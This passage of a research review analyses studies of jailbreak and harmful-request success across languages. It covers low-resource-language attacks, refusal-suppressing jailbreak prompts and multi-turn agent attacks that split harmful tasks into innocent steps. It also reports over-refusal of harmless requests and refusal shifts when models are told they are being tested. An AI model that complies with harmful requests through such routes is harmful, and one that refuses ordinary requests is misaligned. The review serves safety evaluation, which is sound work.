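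Consider two invented models. Both lose the same amount of ability in a distant language, and both refuse less there:

| Model and language | Understands | Complies | Usable | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, near language | 98% | 5% | 95% | 4.7% |
| Strong model, distant language | 50% | 40% | 60% | 12.0% |
| Weak model, near language | 98% | 90% | 95% | 83.8% |
| Weak model, distant language | 50% | 95% | 60% | 28.5% |

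From the near language to the distant one, the strong model's ASR more than doubles and the weak model's falls by two thirds, although both models refuse less often. The product of understanding and usability falls from 0.93 to 0.30, so compliance would have to rise by a factor of 3.1 to keep ASR constant. The strong model's compliance rises by a factor of eight. The weak model already complies with 90% of requests in the near language, so its compliance can barely rise. With these numbers, any model that complies with more than 32% of requests in the near language must have a lower ASR in the distant one.

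The eight real models follow this pattern in Swahili, where the ASR rose in the three models that refuse well in English and fell in the five that do not. The correlations with specialization also fit this pattern. In all five weakly protected models, better reading comprehension was correlated with more harmful answers.

GPT-SW3, built for the Scandinavian languages, had an ASR of 35% in Spanish but only 4% in Russian, although the two languages are about equally far from Swedish in URIEL+ (0.54 and 0.53). A request took 1.7 times as many tokens in Spanish as in Swedish, and 3.4 times as many in Russian. The model's ASR was also between 2% and 5% in Ukrainian, Bulgarian and Arabic, where token counts were about as high as in Russian. It was probably trained on too little text in these scripts to process the requests well. AI Sweden Llama-3, whose tokenizer handles Russian about as efficiently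 as Swedish, had nearly equal ASRs in Spanish (30%) and Russian (27%). High token counts do not explain the whole result, since the effect of distance stayed negative when da Silva and Westphall controlled for them.

Their refusal figures fit this account poorly, because real refusals would mean that the models understood the requests. Outside its own language, GPT-SW3 gave harmful answers to 24% of requests and refused 75%, leaving about 1% for confused or useless answers. In the other four weakly protected models, too, refusals make up about 90% or more of the answers that were not harmful. However, the judge may have counted answers such as "I don't understand the question" as refusals. It is hard to believe that Sagui-7B, which gave harmful answers to 92% of requests in Portuguese, would recognize and reject nearly all of the same requests in Swahili. Native speakers would have to read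 the original answers to settle this.

### Capable models and jailbreak prompts

Atil and colleagues studied six models that are more widely used. Across eight languages, they compared the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests with accuracy on MMMLU, a translated test of general knowledge. The rank correlation was −0.70, so the models were generally safer in the languages where they were more accurate.

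Part of that correlation could come from differences between models, because a stronger model tends to be both more accurate and safer. But the correlation is also between −0.72 and −0.98 within five of the six models, when calculated separately for each from the published figures. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.31, which had an unsafe rate of at most 6% in all eight languages.

Da Silva and Westphall found the opposite for their weakly protected models, where better comprehension went with more harmful answers. The three probabilities can explain both results. Atil and colleagues' six models refuse most plain requests in English, so compliance can rise substantially in languages where the models are less proficient.

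The same study also includes something close to an experiment on this account. Atil and colleagues sent the requests again inside a jailbreak prompt, which forbids typical refusals such as an answer beginning with "Sorry". If the jailbreak pushes compliance close to 100% in every language, the remaining differences should come mainly from understanding and usability. The unsafe rates were:

| Model and prompt | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
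|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 6.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak | 94.5% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain | 2.0% | 3.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, jailbreak | 99.5% | 92.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 71.0% |

English was the safest of these languages for both models when requests were plain, but the least safe when the jailbreak was used. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are more proficient in high-resource languages and therefore better at following the jailbreak's unusual instructions. That is a slightly different explanation, because the model might understand the request in Telugu but not the jailbreak. Under either explanation, a weaker grasp of Telugu reduces the number of harmful answers.

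Qwen2.5-7B may show both effects with plain requests alone. Its accuracy fell from 72% in English to 45% in Bengali, while its unsafe rate rose from 11.5% to 44.5%. In Swahili, where its accuracy was only 35% (guessing would give 25%), the unsafe rate fell to 17%. But on the other set of requests, AdvBench, the unsafe rate was higher in Swahili (36%) than in Bengali (28%).

### Distance from English and the weight of Swahili

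Alongside the eight specialized models, da Silva and Westphall tested Llama-3.1-8B as a reference aligned to English. It was not part of their regression, but it is the model in the study closest to the question of how well English safety training transfers. Its ASR in English was 3%. In the other 12 languages, in order of their distance from English, the results were:

| Language | Distance from English | ASR |
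|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.37 | 13% |
| Portuguese | 0.41 | 10% |
| Norwegian | 0.44 | 7% |
| Swedish | 0.45 | 7% |
| Bulgarian | 0.46 | 20% |
| Ukrainian | 0.46 | 5% |
| Spanish | 0.47 | 6% |
| Finnish | 0.47 | 25% |
| Italian | 0.48 | 6% |
| Arabic | 0.49 | 10% |
| Russian | 0.50 | 8% |
| Swahili | 0.55 | 39% |

The paper gives no correlation for this model, so the following figures are this report's own calculation. If *d* is a language's distance, *a* its ASR in percentage points, and *d̄* and *ā* their averages, the correlation is:

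r = Σ(d − d̄)(a − ā) ÷ √( Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(a − ā)² )

The average distance is 0.4625 and the average ASR is 13%. The numerator of the correlation is 2.29 and the denominator is 5.05, so *r* is 0.45. This moderate correlation between distance and ASR comes almost entirely from Swahili, which contributes (0.55 − 0.4625) × (39 − 13), or 2.275, of the numerator. The contributions of the other 11 languages almost cancel out. Without Swahili, and with the averages recalculated, the correlation is −0.08.

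A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is only 0.13 even with Swahili included.

The three specialized models that refuse well in their own language show a similar pattern when their ASRs are compared with distance from English instead of distance from that language. The correlation is 0.58 for Sabiá-3, 0.55 for LLaMAntino-3-ANITA and 0.25 for BgGPT-Gemma-2. Without Swahili, the correlations fall to −0.08, −0.13 and −0.21, respectively. These results are not independent confirmations, because all the models received the same translated requests and were compared against the same distances.

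Removing Swahili does not prove that distance has no effect, because Swahili is the farthest of the 12 languages from English, where any effect of distance should be largest. Swahili also has the least text on the web, and the table cannot show whether distance or the shortage of text raised its ASR. The other 11 languages do not support an effect of distance.

Finnish and Bulgarian have the next-highest ASRs, at 25% and 20%, although both are about average in distance from English. Translation quality may contribute to the Finnish rate. An automatic check flagged 58 of the Finnish translations, more than in any other language, and the researchers removed 20 of them, using a language model, with no human check, to select which to keep.

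For two of the strong specialized models, distance may still be better measured from English than from the language they specialize in. Sabiá-3's ASR was 1% in English and 5% in Portuguese, and LLaMAntino-3-ANITA's was 1% in English and 8% in Italian. Da Silva and Westphall point out that specialized models can inherit safety training that their base model received mainly in English, and these two may have done so.

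### Are the distances right?

Some of the URIEL+ distances in this study are odd. Norwegian is farther from Portuguese (0.53) than Arabic (0.50) or Swahili (0.48) is, though Norwegian and Portuguese are both Indo-European and use the same alphabet. Norwegian is also the farthest of all the languages from Italian. Swedish and Norwegian speakers can largely understand each other, but their languages are 0.41 apart, almost as far as Swedish is from Finnish (0.44), an unrelated language. Bulgarian is closer to Portuguese (0.38) and Finnish (0.39) than to Ukrainian (0.41), a fellow Slavic language.

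Structural distance need not match how closely languages are related, but Norwegian, Swedish and Danish have such similar grammar that distances of 0.41 between one pair and 0.25 between another probably reflect flaws in the data. Apart from those for Danish and Swahili, the distances from English all lie between 0.41 and 0.50, so an error of a few hundredths can move a language several places in the ranking.

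Random errors in a predictor usually shrink its estimated effect toward zero. Flawed distances could therefore have hidden a real increase in ASR with distance, so the near-zero correlation for the English reference is weak evidence against such an increase. Flawed distances are less likely to explain the strongly negative correlations in the weakly protected models, because those correlations depend heavily on Swahili and Arabic, which are far from Italian and Swedish by almost any measure.

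Da Silva and Westphall conclude that distance does not reliably rank languages by risk and that developers should test each model in each language. Their data support that advice but do not show whether distance has an effect of its own.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of ASR and propose addressing it with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty from a large table of right and wrong answers. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response counts as a right answer.

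The data are large. The researchers tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four settings for randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each answered Deng and colleagues' 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses. The probability of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

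- θ, the model's general safety
- δ, how much safer or less safe that model is in this language
- β, how hard the request is to refuse in English
- γ, how much harder all requests are in this language
- τ, the safety gap, or how much harder this particular request is in this language than β and γ would predict
- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose θ is 2.5, β is 0.5 and α is 1. The model then gives a safe response in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. If γ is 0.5 in Swahili, the probability for an ordinary request falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If one request also has a safety gap of 2, its probability is σ(−0.5), or 38%. An average over all requests would not distinguish a small problem with the whole language from a large problem with a few requests.

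The safety gap was often large enough to matter. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of the requests were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages. The gap was largest for requests about physical crimes such as theft.

Some of these gaps come from translation errors. One of the largest in the data was for a request about how to "hot-wire a car". The Bengali translation asked how to warm a car up, so answering it was not a safety failure. Severe mistranslations caused six of the most extreme gaps, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in the gap.

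The researchers call γ the difficulty of processing a language, but they estimate it only from whether responses were safe. γ therefore doesn't show whether a language model misunderstood a request or understood it and failed to refuse. The statistical model used to estimate γ also has no term for distance. One could compare γ with each language's distance from English, but only for nine languages.

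Their results show that the direction of the language effect depends on the model. On average, GPT and Claude models were less safe outside English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were safer. English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations. Across those 16, 22% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12% of Bengali responses.

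A lack of understanding probably does not explain the ten-point gap. Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages. It found them in about 2% of the answers, and removing those answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. The check counted any answer that engaged with the content as a sign of understanding, so it would miss answers that got the topic right but the details wrong, though it is unlikely to have missed enough of them to account for the gap. Grok may simply be more willing to comply in English, which the three-part account of ASR does not explain.

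The researchers also used their model to predict responses in a language they had left out of the data. The predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.875, compared with 0.939 when the researchers left out random combinations of model, request and language. Whether an answer is safe evidently depends mostly on the model and the request, and less on the language.

### Attacks on agents over many turns

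All of these studies used single requests to a chatbot. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that can carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account. They had a language model play a malicious user. This model followed a plan that divided a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and it rephrased a step whenever the agent refused. It could try up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns per plan. An attack succeeded if the agent completed every step.

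The languages were English, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu, Chinese and Telugu, and the agents ran on Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. To compare languages, Talokar and colleagues used a method from medical statistics that normally predicts how long patients survive:

h(s, language) = h₀(s) × e^β

Here *h* is the chance that plan number *s* succeeds if all earlier plans have failed, and *h*₀ is that chance in English for the same task. The factor e^β is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.5 means each new plan is about 50% more likely to succeed than it would be in English. Because every task has its own *h*₀, differences in difficulty between tasks do not affect the comparison.

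Of the 18 hazard ratios, only five had a 95% interval that excluded 1, the value for no difference from English:

| Model | Language | 95% interval for the hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Next | Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | French | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ukrainian | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Urdu | 1.18 to 2.08 |

The success rates were also close. They ranged from 44% in English to 53% in Hindi for GPT-5.1, and from 60% in English to 69% in Urdu for Gemini 3 Flash. English was the safest language for both models, though by small margins.

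The agents' ability does not explain why the languages were so similar. On harmless versions of the tasks, Qwen3-Next scored 79 out of 100 in English and 76 in Telugu, and the other two models had similarly small differences. Qwen3-Next's lower hazard ratios in Hindi and Telugu seem to come from failing the last of the three conditions, a usable result. Talokar and colleagues report that the agent often called the right tools, but the output did not accomplish the attacker's goal.

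The design may have reduced the effect of language. The attacker could try again after each refusal, and its plans hid the harmful purpose, which made the harm harder for the agent to recognize in any language. Many technical details, such as file names and web addresses, stayed in English. The plans were in English too, although writing them in French, Hindi or Telugu hardly changed how much of the harmful tasks the agents completed.

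The few differences between languages do not follow distance from English. For Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded sooner in French, the closest of the six languages to English, but not clearly sooner in Chinese or Telugu, which are unrelated to English. For Qwen3-Next, Telugu was the safest language.

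## Related and unrelated languages with similar amounts of data

Most of the apparent link between distance and attack success in Llama-3.1-8B came from Swahili, which is both the farthest of the tested languages from English and the one with the least text. To find out which property matters, researchers have to compare languages that differ in distance but have similar amounts of text, or control statistically for the amount of text. No published study seems to have done this for refusal with enough languages to settle the question, though several include comparisons that come close.

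### Separating distance from data

The simplest method is to match languages close to English with distant ones that have about as much text, such as German with Japanese, and compare the attack success rates (ASRs) within each pair. If distance has no effect, the distant language should have the higher ASR in about half of the pairs. With only five pairs, the distant language would have the higher ASR in all five or in none one time in 16 by chance, so this simple count needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

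Regression can use every language, including those without a good match:

ASR = a + b₁ × distance + b₂ × log(amount of text)

Here b₁ is the expected change in ASR when distance rises by one unit and the amount of text stays the same. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the amount of text because an extra million pages should matter much more for a language with one million pages than for one with a billion.

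Partial correlation expresses the same idea as a single number. It is the correlation between distance (D) and ASR (A) that remains after removing what the volume of data (V) predicts about each:

partial correlation = (r_DA − r_DV × r_AV) ÷ √( (1 − r_DV²) × (1 − r_AV²) )

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between distance and ASR, −0.6 between distance and data, and −0.7 between ASR and data. The partial correlation between distance and ASR, controlling for data, is then (0.5 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51), or about 0.14. Most of the original correlation of 0.5 came from the scarcity of text in distant languages. In a regression on the same invented data, the amount of text alone would explain 49% of the variation in ASR, and adding distance would raise this to 50%.

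All three methods depend on a good measure of data volume, and a language's share of the web is only a rough one. Measuring data imperfectly can make distance seem to matter when it doesn't. If distance had no effect of its own and the true correlations with data were still −0.6 and −0.7, distance and ASR would have a correlation of 0.42, entirely because of data. If web share then had a correlation of only 0.8 with the amount of text a model was trained on, the measured correlations with data would shrink to −0.48 and −0.56, and the partial correlation between distance and ASR, controlling for web share, would be 0.21 instead of zero.

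### How many languages a test needs

With 12 languages, a study can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.7. "Reliably" here means an 80% chance of passing the 5% significance test. The number of languages needed to detect a true correlation *r* is roughly:

n = 3 + (2.8 ÷ f(r))², where f(r) = ½ × ln( (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r) )

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 languages, and detecting one of 0.3 requires about 85. Controlling for data volume requires one more language in each case. With 12 languages, the partial correlation of 0.14 in the invented example would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.68, which is compatible with a strong effect in either direction.

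Sending more requests in each language makes each ASR more precise but doesn't add languages. Closely related languages also add less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian share most of their grammar and vocabulary, so a model that refuses well in one will probably refuse well in the others for the same reasons.

### Japanese and Chinese against European languages

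Wang and colleagues provide the clearest natural comparison. They sent three models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages, translated the responses into English, and had an automated judge decide whether the model had complied. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Related to English | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
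|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Over 1% | – | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | Over 1% | Yes | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | Over 1% | Yes | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| French | Over 1% | Yes | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Italian | Over 1% | Yes | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | Over 1% | Yes | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| Polish | Over 1% | Yes | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Russian | Over 1% | Yes | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Japanese | Over 1% | No | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
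| Chinese | Over 1% | No | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Korean | 0.1–1% | No | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Arabic | 0.1–1% | No | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Thai | 0.1–1% | No | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | Under 0.1% | No | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Japanese and Chinese each have more text on the web than Dutch or Polish, yet Llama answered 25% of the harmful requests in Japanese and 3% in Dutch. If only data volume mattered, the models should have refused at least as reliably in Japanese as in Dutch. On average, Llama answered 18.5% in Japanese and Chinese, compared with 3.8% in the seven related languages with plenty of text. The corresponding rates were 18.6% and 11.8% for Qwen, and 4.3% and 1.9% for Gemma.

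In both Llama and Gemma, Japanese and Chinese had the two highest rates of the nine non-English languages with plenty of text. A random order would put these two at the top one time in 36. In Qwen, Dutch ranked between them. All three models received the same translations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments would be.

The gap may instead exist because developers did more safety training in European languages. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) lists the official European Union languages that developers say their models support. For Llama 3, these include German, Spanish, French and Italian but not Dutch or Polish. Llama still answered far fewer harmful requests in Dutch and Polish than in Japanese. Official support therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, although developers can train models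 on languages they don't list.

Judging errors are harder to rule out. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a joint test by government AI institutes found that automated judges differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is the most important language in this comparison, so human ratings of the Japanese answers would be especially useful.

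Even if the gap is real, it may not reflect distance in general. Apart from Yoruba, the languages with the highest rates in all three models were Korean and Japanese, the only two in the table whose basic word order is subject–object–verb (SOV). Arabic is unrelated to English and has its own script, but Llama answered fewer harmful requests in Arabic than in Polish. Russian had rates similar to those of Western European languages, so a different script is evidently not enough to weaken refusal. Word order could be the cause, although realistic changes of word order had little effect on inference in the controlled experiments. Korean and Japanese also build long words from many suffixes and share much of their grammar, so they are closer to one independent case than two.

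A shortage of text can still matter more than any of these differences. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet and has the same basic word order as English, but the models answered more than half of the harmful requests in Yoruba.

### Models trained heavily on Chinese

Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is Chinese, and its models learn from a great deal of Chinese text. If it also trained refusal in Chinese, the relevant measure might be the distance to the nearer of two source languages:

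distance to nearest source = min( distance from English, distance from Chinese )

Wang and colleagues' results give this idea only modest support. Llama answered harmful requests in Chinese at about three times its average rate in the seven related languages, while Qwen's rate was only 1.3 times its average. For Japanese, the ratio was 6.6 in Llama and 1.9 in Qwen. But Qwen answered many more harmful requests in European languages, which leaves less room for a large ratio. Qwen's ratios for Chinese and Japanese were also somewhat lower than Gemma's, but its ratios for Arabic and Thai were lower too, which closeness to Chinese is unlikely to explain.

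Qwen also answered more harmful requests in Chinese (14.9%) than in English (9.6%). With 572 requests in each language, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Chinese therefore doesn't seem to have been as strong a source of refusal as English for this model, however much of the pretraining text was in Chinese.

A second source language also makes the choice of distance measure more important. Japanese is close to Chinese in vocabulary and partly in script, but far from it in word order, since Chinese usually puts the verb before the object and Japanese puts it after. A study of Qwen that measured distance only by word order would miss the shared vocabulary and script, which are the most plausible route by which refusal could spread from Chinese to Japanese.

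### CompositeHarm and languages of India

Two large language families are spoken in neighboring parts of India. Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Gujarati, belong to a branch of Indo-European and are distantly related to English, while Dravidian languages, such as Tamil and Kannada, are unrelated to it. Both groups usually put the verb last and use postpositions, so their basic word order differs little, and comparing them mainly tests the effect of ancestry shared with English.

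Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, used four Indo-Aryan languages and one Dravidian language, Kannada. Their benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 280 requests in each language. Half come from AttaQ, a set of adversarial requests, and half from MMSafetyBench, a set of requests about harms in realistic situations. Bilingual students checked and corrected the machine translations. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and had a larger Llama model judge whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The percentages, averaged over the three models, were:

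| Language | Group | Refused | Harmful (ASR) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | Dravidian | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

Shukla and colleagues conclude that safety training is weaker in languages farther from English. They reason that models learned to recognize harmful requests partly by English wording and sentence structure, so refusal should fail when the structure changes. They also cite, as a comparison, published results for European languages, where refusal rates were above 80% and attack success rates below 5%. They call this comparison conceptual and say a controlled one still needs to be done.

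The European figures come from *Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, 2025), which tested GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL-72B. CompositeHarm tested three other models. *Beyond Words* also used a different judge and only AttaQ requests. In English, its models refused 82.7% of requests, while those in CompositeHarm refused 39.3%, a gap of 43 points. The CompositeHarm models refused slightly more often in Hindi (43.8%) than in English, so the apparent drop from the European refusal rates to the Hindi rate is due to the difference between the studies.

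The ASRs are easier to compare because the English rate was 4.7% in both studies. The European rates still do not rise with distance from English. Averaged over Derner and Batistič's three models, the ASR for plain text was lower in German (3.7%), Valencian (3.0%), Czech (2.3%), French (2.0%) and Spanish (1.3%) than in English. Only Slovenian was higher, at 5.3%. Shukla and colleagues report 4.0% for French, twice the average of the three published rates.

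The paper's own table contains the strongest evidence against its conclusion. Gujarati and Hindi belong to the same branch and have very similar grammar, but their ASRs differ by 15.9 points, almost as much as those of English and Kannada (16.4 points). Gujarati also had a slightly higher ASR than Kannada, even though Gujarati, unlike Kannada, is related to English. The four Indo-Aryan languages averaged 12.2%, nearly nine points below Kannada, but one Dravidian language can't represent the whole family.

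Data volume doesn't fit every result either. Hindi has by far the most text of the five Indian languages and the lowest ASR, but Assamese has even less text than Gujarati and less than half its ASR. The large share of Assamese answers in the "neither" column would suggest that the models understood less, which may partly explain the low ASR. However, that share was nearly as high in English, which contradicts Shukla and colleagues' description of such answers as a failure specific to the Indian languages.

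Script may help explain the ranking. Marathi uses the same script as Hindi, and Assamese uses nearly the same one as Bengali, which has much more text. Gujarati and Kannada each have their own script, and they had the two highest ASRs. A model might handle a language with little text better if it shares a script, and so some tokens, with a related language that has more. This would need testing on other languages, because a pattern noticed after the fact in only five could easily be due to chance.

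The averages also depend heavily on Llama-3-8B, which had an ASR above 45% in both Gujarati and Kannada. That alone adds at least 15 points to each three-model average. GPT-OSS-20B rarely gave harmful answers in any of the languages.

### Refusal odds in Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages

Garg, Mitra and colleagues made a better-balanced comparison in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (October 2026). They tested two Indo-Aryan languages, Hindi and Bengali, and three Dravidian ones, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They mainly wanted to know whether models refuse more often when told that they are being tested, so they put one of five short introductions before each of 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones.

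They also calculated how the odds of refusing a harmful request in each language compared with the odds in English, with the introduction held constant. A ratio above 1 means that the model refused more often than in English:

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.44 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 3.55 | 5.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
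| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.98 | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

In both Qwen models and in Sarvam-M, an Indian model built on one from Mistral, every Dravidian language had lower odds of refusal than both Indo-Aryan languages. Gemma showed nearly the opposite, with by far its highest odds in Kannada and Telugu, which are Dravidian. After correction for the number of tests, 10 of the 20 differences from English were statistically significant, three toward more refusal and seven toward less. None of Sarvam-M's differences was significant.

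Gemma was more cautious in Kannada with both harmful and harmless requests, so its high odds don't mean that it judged requests better there. Without any note about monitoring or testing, it refused 93% of the harmful requests in Kannada and 71.9% in English, but it also refused 14.5% of the harmless ones in Kannada and only 1% in English. Some of the Telugu refusals may also be mistakes by the judge. A native speaker reviewed 320 Telugu labels and rejected 68, in every case because the judge had mistaken compliance for refusal, although 46 of the 68 involved just four requests.

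The separation measure d′ allows for this by comparing refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Averaged over the four models, d′ is 2.93 in English, 2.55 in Hindi, 2.31 in Bengali, 2.15 in Tamil, 2.14 in Telugu and 2.08 in Kannada. These values are calculated from the published refusal rates for prompts without any note about monitoring or testing. All four models, including Gemma, separated the two kinds of request best in English.

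This ranking fits distance by family, with English first, its relatives next and the unrelated languages last. It fits data volume equally well, because Common Crawl has more text in Hindi than in Bengali, and progressively less in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. If family mattered independently of data volume, d′ should drop noticeably between Bengali and Tamil. The drop there is 0.16, less than the 0.24 between Hindi and Bengali, and differences this small could be due to chance.

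Results from Sarvam-M also suggest that data matters more than distance from English. Its developers trained it specifically for Indian languages, and its average d′ was about the same in the Dravidian languages (2.46) as in the Indo-Aryan ones (2.41). Qwen2.5-72B averaged 1.54 in the Dravidian languages and 2.27 in the Indo-Aryan ones. Each language's distance from English is the same for both models, so training is a more likely reason for the difference between them. However, the models also differ in other ways, and Qwen2.5-72B was at a further disadvantage in the Dravidian languages because between 12% and 22% of its answers to harmful requests were cut off at the length limit, compared with almost none in Hindi, Bengali and English.

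### Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Maltese

The European Union has 24 official languages, of which 20 are Indo-European. Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian belong to the Uralic family, and Maltese is a Semitic language related to Arabic. For each of these four, there is at least one Indo-European official language with a similar amount of web text. Kanepajs and colleagues list these shares of Common Crawl:

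| Language unrelated to English | Share | Indo-European languages with similar shares |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 0.565% | Greek (0.563%), Romanian (0.578%) |
| Finnish | 0.347% | Slovak (0.402%), Bulgarian (0.300%) |
| Estonian | 0.129% | Lithuanian (0.155%), Latvian (0.088%) |
| Maltese | 0.004% | Irish (0.007%) |

All but Greek and Bulgarian use the Latin alphabet, so script would interfere less than it does in comparisons with Japanese or Kannada.

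Kanepajs and colleagues tested five leading models of 2024 in all 24 languages, using Google Translate to translate 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Another language model classified each answer as accepted, rejected or unclear. They then predicted the probability of a harmful answer from the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl:

| Model | Coefficient | Significant |
|---|---|---|
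| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.06 | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | Yes |

A negative coefficient means that the model gave more harmful answers in languages with less text. If the logarithms are natural and the shares are in percent, the formula for GPT-4o predicts an ASR of about 4% in English and 13% in Maltese. For harmless requests, the researchers found no significant relation between the amount of text in a language and refusals in any model.

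The regression includes neither language family nor distance, so it can't show whether the Uralic languages and Maltese did worse than their matches. The omission could also distort the estimated effect of the amount of data. Irish and Maltese have much less text than the other 22 languages, so they strongly influence the slope. Both are also far from English in some respects, since Maltese belongs to another family and Irish puts the verb first. If distance does weaken refusal, the regression would count part of that effect as an effect of having less text.

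Adding a family variable to these data would help, but probably not enough. With 100 requests per language and an ASR of around 6%, the difference between two languages has a margin of error of about 6.6 points. Averaging over four matched pairs reduces the margin to about 3.3 points, so only a fairly large effect would show up clearly.

The pairs are also imperfect tests of distance. Finnish and Estonian are unrelated to English but, like English, usually put the verb before the object. Maltese has borrowed much of its vocabulary from Sicilian, Italian and, more recently, English, so it may share more words with English than Irish does. If so, Irish is closer to English by family and Maltese by vocabulary, and the two measures would predict different results for this pair.

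Translation errors matter more when so few attacks succeed. A native speaker of Latvian reviewed 19 translated requests that GPT-4o had accepted and found two had become harmless in translation. One English request was for ways to take advantage of marginalized groups in business, but the Latvian version was for ways to make use of such groups' advantages.

Da Silva and Westphall also tested one of these matched pairs, Finnish and Bulgarian, on Llama-3.1-8B. The ASR was higher in Finnish, as family distance would predict, but the difference was within the margin of error.

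### Eighteen languages in four tiers

Minionese, the benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues, covers a wider range of languages. They group 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available:

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

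The researchers sent each request in four forms: an ordinary translation, a version that mixed English with the other language, a version in another script, and one that had gone through repeated machine translation. They then classified each combination of language and form by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. The percentage of combinations in which it mostly refused was:

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
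|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 75 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | 88 | 50 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 75 | 75 | 31 |

The models refused about as consistently in the second tier as in the first, which is mostly European, and the large drop came between the second and third tiers. If distance from English were the main cause, refusals should already have dropped clearly in the second tier, which includes Arabic, Korean and Japanese, all unrelated to English. However, this measure counts a language in which a model answers 25% of harmful requests the same as one in which it answers 3%, so it would hide the gap that Wang and colleagues found between Japanese and Dutch.

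In the lowest tier, Scottish Gaelic is the only relative of English. With ordinary translations, Llama's ASR was 98% in Gaelic, 100% in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu. Qwen's was 90% in Gaelic and 75% in Yoruba. Being related to English evidently gave Gaelic no protection, which agrees with the first tests of GPT-4. But when a model refuses almost nothing, any other property of the language can make little difference.

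Guaraní and Javanese, the other two languages in that tier, had more surprising results. Neither is related to English, yet attacks on Llama in these languages must have succeeded only around 50% of the time on average, since the average for the whole tier was just under 80%. Ifebi and colleagues count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so poor comprehension would not by itself explain the lower rates.

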